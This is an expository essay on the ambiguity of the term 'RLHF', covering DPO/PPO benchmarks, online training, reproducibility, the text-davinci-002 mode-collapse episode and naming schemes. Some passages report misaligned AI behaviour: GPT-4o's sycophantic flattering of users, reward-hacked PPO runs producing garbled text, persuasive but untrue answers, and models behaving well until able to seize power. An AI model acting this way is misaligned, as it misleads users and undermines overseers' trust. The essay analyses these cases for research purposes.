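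Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured these influences separately. They wrote of learning from preferences rather than RLHF because, as they explained in a footnote, the human and reinforcement learning parts "are not always present". They started with Tülu 2 13B after supervised fine-tuning, which averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

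The researchers first kept the algorithm fixed, using DPO to train the model separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Its average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The lowest came from training on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. That training also cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The highest average came from UltraFeedback, whose preferences were labeled by AI.

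Then they compared DPO and PPO on five datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both methods. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's human comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every training dataset, by 0.7 points on average. But DPO trained on UltraFeedback outscored PPO trained on Anthropic's human comparisons by 3.1 points, so a paper that compared those two runs as "DPO" and "RLHF" would rank the algorithms backwards. The overall average also combines a 2.9-point gain for PPO on coding with a 2.5-point loss on truthfulness. Two researchers using different benchmarks could therefore have found clear but opposite winners.

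Ivison and colleagues also varied PPO's reward model and its prompts. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Prompts turned out to be riskier. When they repeated the work on Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with the large reward model 65.8. They then changed PPO's prompts to include more maths and coding, and its average fell to 58.9, below the 61.3 of the model before any preference training. (One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better than PPO in the Llama 3 experiments. The scores show the opposite, except with the changed prompts.)

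The choice of reward model can similarly change the outcome of a comparison. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), PPO with any reasonably good reward model roughly matched Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO model. It did much worse when the reward model was trained from a different base model than the policy, or on different prompts than the PPO run used. These results suggest that downloading a well-ranked reward model and running PPO against it, a natural way to build an "RLHF" baseline, can easily produce a bad one.

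Even with the same labels, PPO and DPO train on different data, because PPO uses answers that the policy has just generated. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated this difference in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the IPO loss throughout and changing only the source of the answers. The offline version learned from a fixed dataset. In the online version, the current policy generated pairs of answers, and a preference model trained on that same dataset picked the better one.

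The experiments covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human raters, relabelling all the data at the start and judging the trained 770-million-parameter policies at the end. Tang and colleagues compared policies that were equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. The online version generally did better at a given distance, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. They tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so uneven tuning can't explain the gap.

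They then tested whether online training did better only because it saw better answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them as a fixed dataset. This barely helped offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Pairs of much better answers, written by the finished online policy, also helped little. Offline training did improve with answers close to those the starting model would write. The benefit seems to come from training a policy on answers it is currently likely to give, and readers can't tell from a dataset's name or size whether it contains such answers. The models were small and no person judged the results, so the gap may differ in size for larger systems.

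*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study at Meta, suggests that the gap persists. Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For maths, a program checked the answers. For chat, a reward model scored answers to real users' prompts, and the best and worst answers became a pair for DPO. Offline DPO used answers from the starting model only. Semi-online DPO updated the answer-writing copy of the model every few steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. The first column below gives accuracy on maths problems, and the other two give scores from GPT-4 models.

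| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, two runs both called DPO scored 30 points apart. Online DPO and GRPO, which have very different losses, scored 8 points apart on that benchmark and 4 points apart on Arena-Hard, with the order reversed. So the source of the answers mattered more than the choice between a direct alignment loss and a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model tended to give long answers higher scores, which may have inflated the chat scores somewhat, although AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

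These results support Tang and colleagues and suggest that much of PPO's lead in the 2024 comparisons came from training on fresh answers. They fit less well with Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, where DPO on the model's own answers did worse than no preference training. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues inserted a solution from the dataset when the model found none. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems, so every answer came from the model.

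*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* also found a limited advantage for online training. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on school maths and DPO scored 49.1%. On harder competition problems, the five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another, and GRPO came fourth. The study has no online results for its larger models.

### Results that others cannot reproduce

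Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set out to reproduce the summarisation results of Stiennon and colleagues. They had code, data and a trained model released by OpenAI, which is more than most people repeating an experiment have. They still had to document more than 20 details that could affect the outcome, and guess what OpenAI had done for some of them.

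One detail is dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a slightly different probability each time the program computes it. PPO's probability ratio then differs from 1 even when the policy has not changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Another is the end-of-text token, which many programs also use to pad short examples to a standard length. Because training ignores padding, the model never learns to stop, and its summaries continue past where they should end.

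The original program also seemed to give a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end marker, which pushes the policy towards short, finished summaries. Huang and colleagues inferred this from the behaviour of OpenAI's model and from related code. An optional step that rescales the rewards made the summaries shorter, and the judge chose them less often. The term "RLHF" specifies none of these choices, and "PPO" specifies few of them.

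With the details included, the reproduction largely worked. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

Two of the four runs of the smallest model failed, even though all four used the same code, data and settings. GPT-3.5 preferred the failed runs' summaries less than 20% of the time, and some of the text ran whole sentences together without spaces. Yet these two runs achieved a higher reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, than the other two. The small reward model was probably the cause, since it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger reward models. A researcher who ran the smallest model only once could have reported either a success or a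 failure, depending on the run.

Repeating a training run with different seeds shows how much scores vary by chance only if the seed affects the run. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, repeated runs at first gave identical results because a bug kept the seed from reaching the code that orders the data. After the fix, DPO's scores at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2 points. The scoring rule can change results by much more. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% of the school maths problems right if any correct final answer counted, but 10.7% if the answer had to be in the expected format.

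Small improvements are hard to trust. On AlpacaEval 2, Yang and colleagues report that their new method won 25.15% of comparisons, against 24.60% for DPO. After correction for length, their method led the next best by 0.66 points. Lanchantin and colleagues report standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points on the same benchmark, and those don't include the variation from retraining with a different seed.

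### Whether the name is to blame

One could fairly object that these are faults of reporting and have little to do with the word "RLHF". Xu, Ivison, Tang and Huang all say which algorithms and data they used, so their readers can tell what "RLHF" means in each case.

The experiments mostly support this answer. Two PPO runs solved 18.0% and 44.4% of introductory problems, and two DPO runs scored 53.2 and 83.1. Replacing "RLHF" with the algorithm's name would not have distinguished the runs in either pair. Exact names also don't stop papers from repeating old claims after contrary results have appeared. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) states that PPO "exhibits suboptimal performance compared to DPO" and cites the original DPO paper from 2023. That statement names both algorithms correctly, but it is misleading because Xu and colleagues had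 published contrary results a year and a half earlier.

Recent papers also show that a paper can use the loose term and still report its method carefully. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) heads its description "RLHF (PPO)", then names the reward model and dataset and gives the batch size, the clip range, both learning rates and a KL coefficient of 0.001. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the heading "RLHF" alone, but the text beneath it lists the settings and specifies PPO with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters.

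The term itself can mislead when a claim is repeated without its details. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes DPO as an alternative to RLHF, whereas Xu and colleagues class DPO as a "reward-free" kind of RLHF. A summary saying that a new method "outperforms RLHF" would therefore imply that it beats DPO under Xu and colleagues' usage, but not under the other. Saying "outperforms PPO" would avoid this ambiguity.

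The label "RLHF" can also stand for the whole of post-training. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares how well Meta's language models forecast before and after post-training. Its tables label the difference as the effect of RLHF, but an appendix explains that this is shorthand, because the difference also includes the effects of instruction tuning, safety filtering and work on the format of answers. Meta has not released the models from the stages in between, so nobody outside the company can separate these effects. The main text uses the accurate term, "post-training", but a reader who relies only on the tables will wrongly attribute the whole difference to RLHF.

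These papers are too few to show how often such mistakes happen, and none of the experiments tested whether a different word would prevent them. The evidence so far suggests that most of the damage to comparisons comes from untuned baselines, unmatched data and missing settings, which the term "RLHF" makes easier to overlook.

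## What the loose term costs in public discussion

Papers that use "RLHF" loosely usually give the details somewhere. Forum posts, company announcements and news stories often don't, and most of their readers couldn't check them anyway. In one well-documented case, people who follow AI closely attributed a model's odd behaviour to RLHF for months, though OpenAI had trained the model in another way.

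### The model that liked the number 97

In 2022, OpenAI sold developers several language models, including text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 that followed instructions. That November, a researcher who writes as janus published a post on the forum LessWrong called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse, a term from earlier research on image generators, means that a model keeps producing a few outputs when many are possible.

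In the post's first example, janus asked the model whether bugs are real. It tended to reply, in nearly the same words each time, that there was no one answer, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. Another forum user who repeated the test found that about 36% of replies began by saying there was no one answer, while half simply said that bugs are real. When janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 spread its choices fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while the newer model strongly favored 97. When the newer model continued a story about a lawyer hired to represent a chatbot, the narrator kept walking out just as the story was getting started.

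RLHF seemed a natural explanation. A pretrained model learns to spread its probability over every plausible continuation. Reinforcement learning rewards whole outputs, so a policy might concentrate its probability on a few that score well.

Later that month, janus heard from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus apologised for contributing to a "misinformation cascade" and told readers of the original post to replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" wherever it described this model's training. By then janus had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

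OpenAI soon published a description of the method, which it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". It was supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written and on answers from OpenAI's models that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

FeedME is not RLHF if the term means the three-stage procedure or the objective. It arguably is in the broad sense, since people's ratings decided which of the models' answers the new model would copy. Some forum users went further and called this kind of training reinforcement learning, with some justification. If a policy gets a reward of 1 for each answer scored 7 and 0 for any other, the REINFORCE update without a baseline is the same, up to a constant, as the update for fine-tuning on the 7s alone. But this requires the answers to come from the policy being trained, and Jan Leike, who worked on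 the models at OpenAI, said that FeedME's samples came from "a mix of previously trained models". The new model copied a fixed set of answers, so its own mistakes and habits did not affect what it learned from next.

So the post's original title was defensible in the broad sense of "RLHF", but its explanation depended on the narrow sense. The suspicion about collapse was based on how reinforcement learning works, and the label made it easy to assume that reinforcement learning had been used.

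RLHF may still have contributed to some of the examples. If the models that wrote FeedME's samples had been trained with reinforcement learning and had already collapsed, text-davinci-002 could have learned their habits from those samples. OpenAI did not say how it had trained those models.

### Whether OpenAI misled its readers

The mistake was easy to make. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its developer service. It called RLHF "our core technique" for training them and described the three stages. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the models available to customers were "updated versions trained using the same human feedback data", with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a later publication. OpenAI's documentation also called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT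 model.

In February 2025, a forum poster accused OpenAI of lying about this. The poster challenged others to find anyone who had read the announcement correctly before OpenAI published its fuller description, and argued that the company had at the very least been extremely misleading for most of 2022. Someone replied, agreeing that the documentation was easy to misread and that OpenAI as an organisation had done little to correct the impression. But they said that individual researchers had tried to clear it up, and that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the InstructGPT paper.

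The footnote discloses that the methods differed, so the charge of lying is hard to sustain. But "slightly different" is a poor description, because FeedME left out two of the three stages described in the main text, including reinforcement learning. Even a careful reader of the footnote would probably have concluded that the deployed models had been trained with some variant of RLHF. In the broad sense of the term they had, which is presumably why someone at OpenAI could find the wording acceptable.

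### Whether RLHF makes models repetitive

OpenAI released a closely related model, text-davinci-003, on 28 November 2022, which let outsiders compare the two. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, the new model was a "true" RLHF model, trained with PPO against a reward model. Scale supplied the human feedback for it.

In early 2023, researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, measured how spread out each model's choices were. They used entropy, which for a set of options with probabilities p is

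$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A model that picks every whole number from 0 to 100 equally often has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If it picks 97 70% of the time and the other numbers equally often, the entropy falls to 2.87 bits.

The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. On another request for a random number, the pretrained model had the lowest entropy of the three models. Across four prompts, two of them from janus's post, the researchers found no consistent ranking. They also gave the story about the chatbot's lawyer to the original GPT-3, and in six of its ten continuations someone left. This test is weak evidence because they had lowered the sampling randomness, which makes any model more repetitive.

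They also found that the original comparison mixed the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of a different starting point. The text-davinci models were built on a newer pretrained model, code-davinci-002, not on the original GPT-3 they were compared with. The Conjecture researchers had made the same mistake at first, and commenters corrected them.

Critics replied that next-token entropy can miss the kind of repetition people complain about. OpenAI researchers once trained a model too hard to maximize a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories all ended up at wedding parties. Such a model can still vary its wording even when its stories all lead to the same event. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports the distinction between variety in next-token predictions and variety in finished outputs. It measured the two separately and found that supervised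 and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

The verdict on a model can depend heavily on the test, as it did with poetry. Scale asked for rhyming poems and praised text-davinci-003 for rhyming where text-davinci-002 mostly failed. Forum users complained that the newer model wrote cheerful rhymes whatever they asked for.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran the first careful experiment on the question in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, and credited janus with the hypothesis. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO against a reward model. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The researchers measured how much the summaries varied in wording and, using a sentence-comparison model, in meaning. They also measured how often the summaries contradicted one another.

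The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, but differed little in contradictions. Its summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, which is closer to what janus had described. The reward model alone did not explain this similarity across posts. When the researchers used it only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as the supervised model's summaries without this selection.

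This is good but limited evidence that RLHF in the narrow sense can reduce variety. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in early tests on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts. They did not compare against the pretrained model, so the experiment does not measure how much variety the supervised stage had already removed. Strengthening the KL penalty reduced variety further, which is hard to explain from the objective because a strong enough penalty should reproduce the supervised model.

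Low variety is not always a fault. If a model thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, most users would rather it always answered "probably" than answered "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest. Casper and colleagues similarly note that mode collapse can help or harm depending on the case. They also cite a harm that is harder to defend: OpenAI found that RLHF worsened GPT-4's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

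### Other causes of repetition

The objective itself can produce a favourite number. Suppose the reference model picks each number from 0 to 100 equally often, and the reward model scores 97 higher than the rest by 0.1. With β at 0.02, as in InstructGPT's training, the best policy multiplies the odds of 97 by e⁵, or about 148, and picks it 60% of the time. With β at 1, it picks 97 about 1% of the time, much as before. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot reward a good spread of answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that collapse persists even when developers tune their training carefully because the goal is to maximise expected reward.

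Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people supplying the preferences. They found that raters tend to favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. A simple model shows what this could do. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is its real quality, q, plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. Putting that score into the solution of the RLHF objective gives

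$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

If three answers are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, training on unbiased ratings would leave those probabilities unchanged. With α twice as large as β, they become 78%, 17% and 5%. More labels would not correct this shift, because the reward model has already learned the raters' preferences correctly.

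This account doesn't require reinforcement learning. DPO has the same solution under ideal conditions, so it would pass on the same bias. FeedME could too, if raters gave more 7s to familiar answers. On this explanation, the problem comes from the "human feedback" in RLHF, while janus had suspected the "reinforcement learning". Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost variety without changing the training, by asking the model to state several answers with their probabilities.

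Supervised fine-tuning can remove even more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied the Olmo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), using the copies that the developers released from every stage of training. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. A third, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

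| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think's supervised examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains much of the difference at that stage, although Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model, which complicates the comparison. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers disappearing. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

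None of these stages was RLHF in the narrow sense, so the study doesn't measure how much variety RLHF removes. But it shows that a model can lose most of its variety by copying other models' answers, without any reward. Copying selected answers from other models was also a large part of FeedME. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore a plausible cause of what janus saw, but OpenAI has not released the data needed to check this.

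*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, produce answers that vary more than the target does, so collapse is not inevitable.

The original claim was therefore wrong about text-davinci-002, in the sense janus intended. The broader claim that RLHF reduces variety has held up in at least one controlled experiment, but other kinds of training also reduce it, sometimes more severely. Later writers have taken account of this to varying degrees. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, published about three months after the correction, still presented mode collapse as a well-understood difference between pretrained models and those fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, apparently citing janus. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites janus more accurately, for a loss of variety during "finetuning". The web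 page *Generative AI mode collapse* first attributes the problem to "preference-learning approaches like RLHF", then adds instruction-tuning as a cause.

### Arguments about whether RLHF is good for safety

"Is RLHF good?" is harder to answer than a factual question about one model, because people who argue about it are often answering different questions. In his December 2022 post, which used the term broadly, Buck Shlegeris separated about a dozen of these questions and answered each. The table lists six of them.

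| Question | Shlegeris's answer |
|---|---|
| Is RLHF with unaided human judges a promising way to build a safe and very powerful AI? | No. He considered it the baseline of hardly trying. |
| Could training on some overseer's evaluations be part of a plan that works? | Yes, very likely. |
| Would better RLHF methods amount to a solid plan? | No. They would not fix judges' mistakes or stop a model from behaving well until it could seize power. |
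| Has work on RLHF done great harm by making AI easier to sell? | Unsure. It had quite plausibly sped up AI development. |
| Is RLHF more dangerous than prompting a model carefully or filtering its outputs? | Probably not, and it may be safer than prompting. |
| Should researchers work on safety methods that use RLHF as a component? | Yes. |

Someone who says RLHF is hopeless may be answering the first question, and someone who calls it essential may be answering the second, so both can be right. The fourth question is about the effects of past research, not whether the method works.

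One commenter objected that the list answers the easy questions at length but barely addresses the hard one. Almost everyone agrees that RLHF with unaided judges is not enough, and that some kind of training on feedback will be useful. People disagree about the last question in the table, and Shlegeris gave little argument for his answer. He replied that people do confuse these questions, and that some of his other answers were controversial too. The objection is still a fair warning, because separating the meanings of a term does not provide evidence about any of them, and agreement on the easy questions can make the answer to the hard one look better supported than it is.

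The question about filtering led to an argument that depended on another ambiguity. Raters may prefer an impressive made-up answer to an honest "I don't know", but in ordinary text, writing that sounds well reasoned is more likely to be correct. A commenter argued that filtering a pretrained model's answers would keep this connection, while reinforcement learning would break it by training the model directly to impress the raters.

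Shlegeris answered that, mathematically, the best policy under a KL penalty is the pretrained model's distribution reweighted towards answers with higher rewards. He saw no reason why that should be worse than picking the best of several samples. Another commenter then described a model with two components, one producing answers that were both true and persuasive and the other producing answers that were only persuasive. If the second component's answers were slightly more persuasive, reinforcement learning would rely on it entirely and the answers would become no truer. Filtering would still select for true answers, because truth and persuasiveness were correlated in the original mixture.

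Each argument holds for a different sense of RLHF. Shlegeris was describing the solution to the objective. The counterexample describes a training procedure whose policy cannot represent that solution, as the counterexample's inventor recognised.

Davidad's proposed terms "Vanilla-RLHF-Plan" and "Broadly-Construed-RLHF" deal with the most common confusion, between RLHF as a whole safety plan and RLHF as one part of a plan. The compendium that adopted these terms lists 20 problems with the vanilla plan for the broad version to address. Separating the two is clearer than debating whether "RLHF" has the problems. According to the compendium, the last four problems are not specific to RLHF, since no existing technique solves them.

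The two names can still easily be misunderstood. The plain version means the kind of training used for ChatGPT, which OpenAI has changed several times. The split also leaves it unclear where RLAIF belongs. It would not have helped with text-davinci-002 either, because people were confused about what OpenAI had done, and nobody was proposing a safety plan.

The argument can also depend on how much RLHF a model received. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant guessed that RLHF explained most of ChatGPT's success, because it was "the only substantial difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The other side called the difference between text-davinci-002's supervised tuning and text-davinci-003's RLHF "modest". If the first view is right, researchers who developed RLHF for safety reasons may have greatly accelerated the commercial race.

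The two sides used different baselines. The change from GPT-3 to ChatGPT includes all the fine-tuning on human feedback, but also a switch to a newer pretrained model, so even RLHF in the broad sense was not the only substantial difference. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closer to isolating what the reward model and reinforcement learning added.

Scale published figures on that smaller step. The two models sorted 250 restaurant and business reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 got 87.2% right and text-davinci-002 got 91.6%. Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it averaged 42 words, against 23 for text-davinci-002. On this evidence, RLHF added little to what a skilled user could already get from the model but made it much easier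 for everyone else to use. That could be a large effect for a product aimed at the general public, so the figures do not settle the argument. Scale had a commercial interest in showing that human feedback was worth buying.

### What the public hears

Companies use the term in more than one sense. In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI defined RLHF as a technique that "uses human preferences as a reward signal to fine-tune our models". That is close to the broad sense, and FeedME might fit it if a score of 7 counts as a reward. The same page then described a procedure with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO, which FeedME does not fit. Scale's "true" RLHF model was trained with PPO against a reward model, a standard that also excludes DPO. A journalist could quote any of these descriptions accurately, and each would give readers a different idea of which models were trained with RLHF.

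The term can also hide what went wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they were angry or making bad decisions. OpenAI said it trained its models on several rewards at once, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

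The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists sycophancy and a preference for long answers as common failures of RLHF. So "RLHF made ChatGPT sycophantic" would be a reasonable summary in the broad sense, because user ratings are human feedback. But it leaves out what changed, since earlier versions of ChatGPT had also learned from human feedback and OpenAI had not withdrawn them for sycophancy.

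The change matters because it can reverse which answer the model learns to prefer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and user ratings favour the flattering one by 2 points. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Both models learn from human feedback with the same algorithm.

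OpenAI's explanation raises narrow questions, such as how much weight to give a quick click from a user who has no instructions and may enjoy the compliment. A trained rater whose guide warns against flattery also gives human feedback, and might have marked the same answer down. A reader who blames RLHF in general might miss this difference and conclude that OpenAI should stop using people's judgements.

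Still, the broad sense is enough for most people who read about chatbots. They need to know that people's approval shaped the model, that approval is not the same as truth, and that a pleasing answer may therefore be wrong. A news story that explained KL penalties or distinguished PPO from DPO would add little to that warning and would lose readers. The broad sense is also fairly safe for describing a model in general terms.

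"RLHF" is too vague when someone uses it to explain what caused a particular behaviour or what would fix it. A more specific description can still be short. "OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to the rewards" takes no more technical knowledge to understand than "RLHF", and a lay reader learns more from it.

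## More exact ways to describe a training method

Many researchers who find "RLHF" too narrow or too vague have switched to another general name. Others describe each method by its parts, which takes more words but is more precise.

### Substitute names

| Name | Includes | Leaves out | Leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization | RLHF, DPO and DPO's variants | Supervised fine-tuning | Whether scores for single answers count |
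| Preference tuning | All of those, and fine-tuning on highly rated answers | Pretraining | Whether the first supervised stage counts |
| Direct alignment algorithms | DPO and its variants | PPO and other methods that need a separate reward model | Whether the policy can learn from new answers |
| Post-training | Everything after pretraining | Pretraining | Almost everything else |

"Preference optimization" is the closest substitute for "RLHF". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, uses it as a heading for both RLHF and DPO. In an introductory blog post, Guo and Xiong call it "slightly more general" than RLHF because it includes methods without reinforcement learning, so using it avoids the argument about whether DPO is RLHF. But their summary of the training stages describes the data as pairs of answers, one better than the other. That description excludes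 text-davinci-002, because OpenAI's raters scored its training answers one at a time. The name is also easy to confuse with direct preference optimization (DPO), which is only one of the methods it covers.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses "preference tuning" more broadly. It covers PPO, DPO, Nash learning and what it calls "SFT-like" methods, for models that produce images and speech as well as text. The training of text-davinci-002 would fit among the SFT-like methods. Despite the words "human feedback" in its title, the survey also lists Anthropic's training on AI feedback and a method in which a model rewards its own answers.

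Lambert promoted the name "direct alignment algorithms", but admits in his lecture slides that it "didn't stick much". Some academics do use it. Gorbatovski and colleagues put it in a title, and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) divides preference learning into RLHF and direct alignment algorithms. Lambert means methods that work like DPO on a fixed set of preferences, but *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* requires only that there is no separate reward model. If people labelled new answers from the policy every week and developers trained on them with DPO's loss, the method would fit the second definition but not the first.

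"Post-training" is the safest of the four names and the least informative. Lanchantin and colleagues use it interchangeably with "alignment" to cover everything from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO. Other writers use "alignment" for the goal of making a system behave as people want, so treating the two words as synonyms makes "alignment" ambiguous.

These names help with the disputes over reinforcement learning and reward models, but like "RLHF", they don't indicate whether people or models judged the answers.

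### Model, data, feedback and algorithm

*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by four parts: the model being trained, the data it learns from, the feedback on that data, and the algorithm that uses the feedback to update the model. The paper argues against the usual split between reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and supervised methods such as DPO, because the split hides how much the two have in common.

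To show what they share, Gao and colleagues borrow an equation from the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO. In simplified form, ignoring the length of the answers, the update to the policy is

$$\nabla = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,c(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

D is the source of the prompts and answers. The coefficient c depends on the feedback and the algorithm. The update makes an answer more likely when c is positive and less likely when c is negative.

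Suppose the data contain a good answer and a bad one to the same prompt. Each method multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by a coefficient. Fine-tuning on good answers alone uses 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one. DPO with β at 0.1 uses 0.05 and −0.05 at the start of training. GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty uses 1 and −1. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because developers choose a different learning rate for each method, but the signs are comparable, and they show that only the first method makes no use of the bad answer.

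The equation also separates the source of the answers, D, from the algorithm. DPO, for example, can learn from a fixed dataset or from new answers, and this choice mattered a great deal in the experiments by Tang, Lanchantin and their colleagues.

The words "online" and "offline" are a poor way to describe a training method, because introductions to the field disagree about their meaning as much as theorists do. Gao and colleagues class PPO with a fixed reward model as online, while Guo and Xiong class it as offline. Yet Guo and Xiong call DPO fully online if every batch is labeled by an approximation of people's preferences, which a fixed reward model is. Gao and colleagues are also inconsistent, since they write in their main text that DPO need not be offline but class it as offline in their appendix. It is clearer to state what produced the answers and what judged them.

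The scheme is less helpful on two of the disputed points. Gao and colleagues count both human labels and hand-written rules, such as whether a program passes its tests, as "direct feedback". They also group algorithms by how many answers the update needs at once, which suits a mathematical comparison. This puts PPO in the same group as fine-tuning on selected answers, and DPO and GRPO each in a different one. A reader who knows only the group therefore cannot tell whether the developers used reinforcement learning.

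### Three theoretical axes

Raheja and Pochhi sort methods along three axes. The first is the preference model (such as Bradley-Terry), which is the assumed link between an answer's quality and people's choices. The second is regularization, meaning whether and how the method keeps the policy near a reference model. The third is the data distribution, meaning whether training uses a fixed dataset, new answers or both, and how well the data cover the answers the policy might give. PPO and DPO both use the Bradley-Terry model, but PPO has an explicit KL penalty and learns from new answers, while DPO has an implicit penalty and learns from a fixed dataset.

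This briefly explains why the two can give different results. But it doesn't specify whether humans or an AI provided the labels, so DPO gets the same description in both cases. The table of methods also assigns GRPO a Bradley-Terry preference model, which GRPO does not need when the reward comes from a test.

Raheja and Pochhi call their scheme "predictive" because particular combinations of choices along its axes should lead to particular failures. But they give opposite predictions about mode collapse. In their introduction, they attribute it to KL penalties that are too strong, while in their table of failures they attribute it to weak regularization and recommend a stronger penalty. A developer with a repetitive model would not know whether to raise or lower β, the coefficient of the KL penalty.

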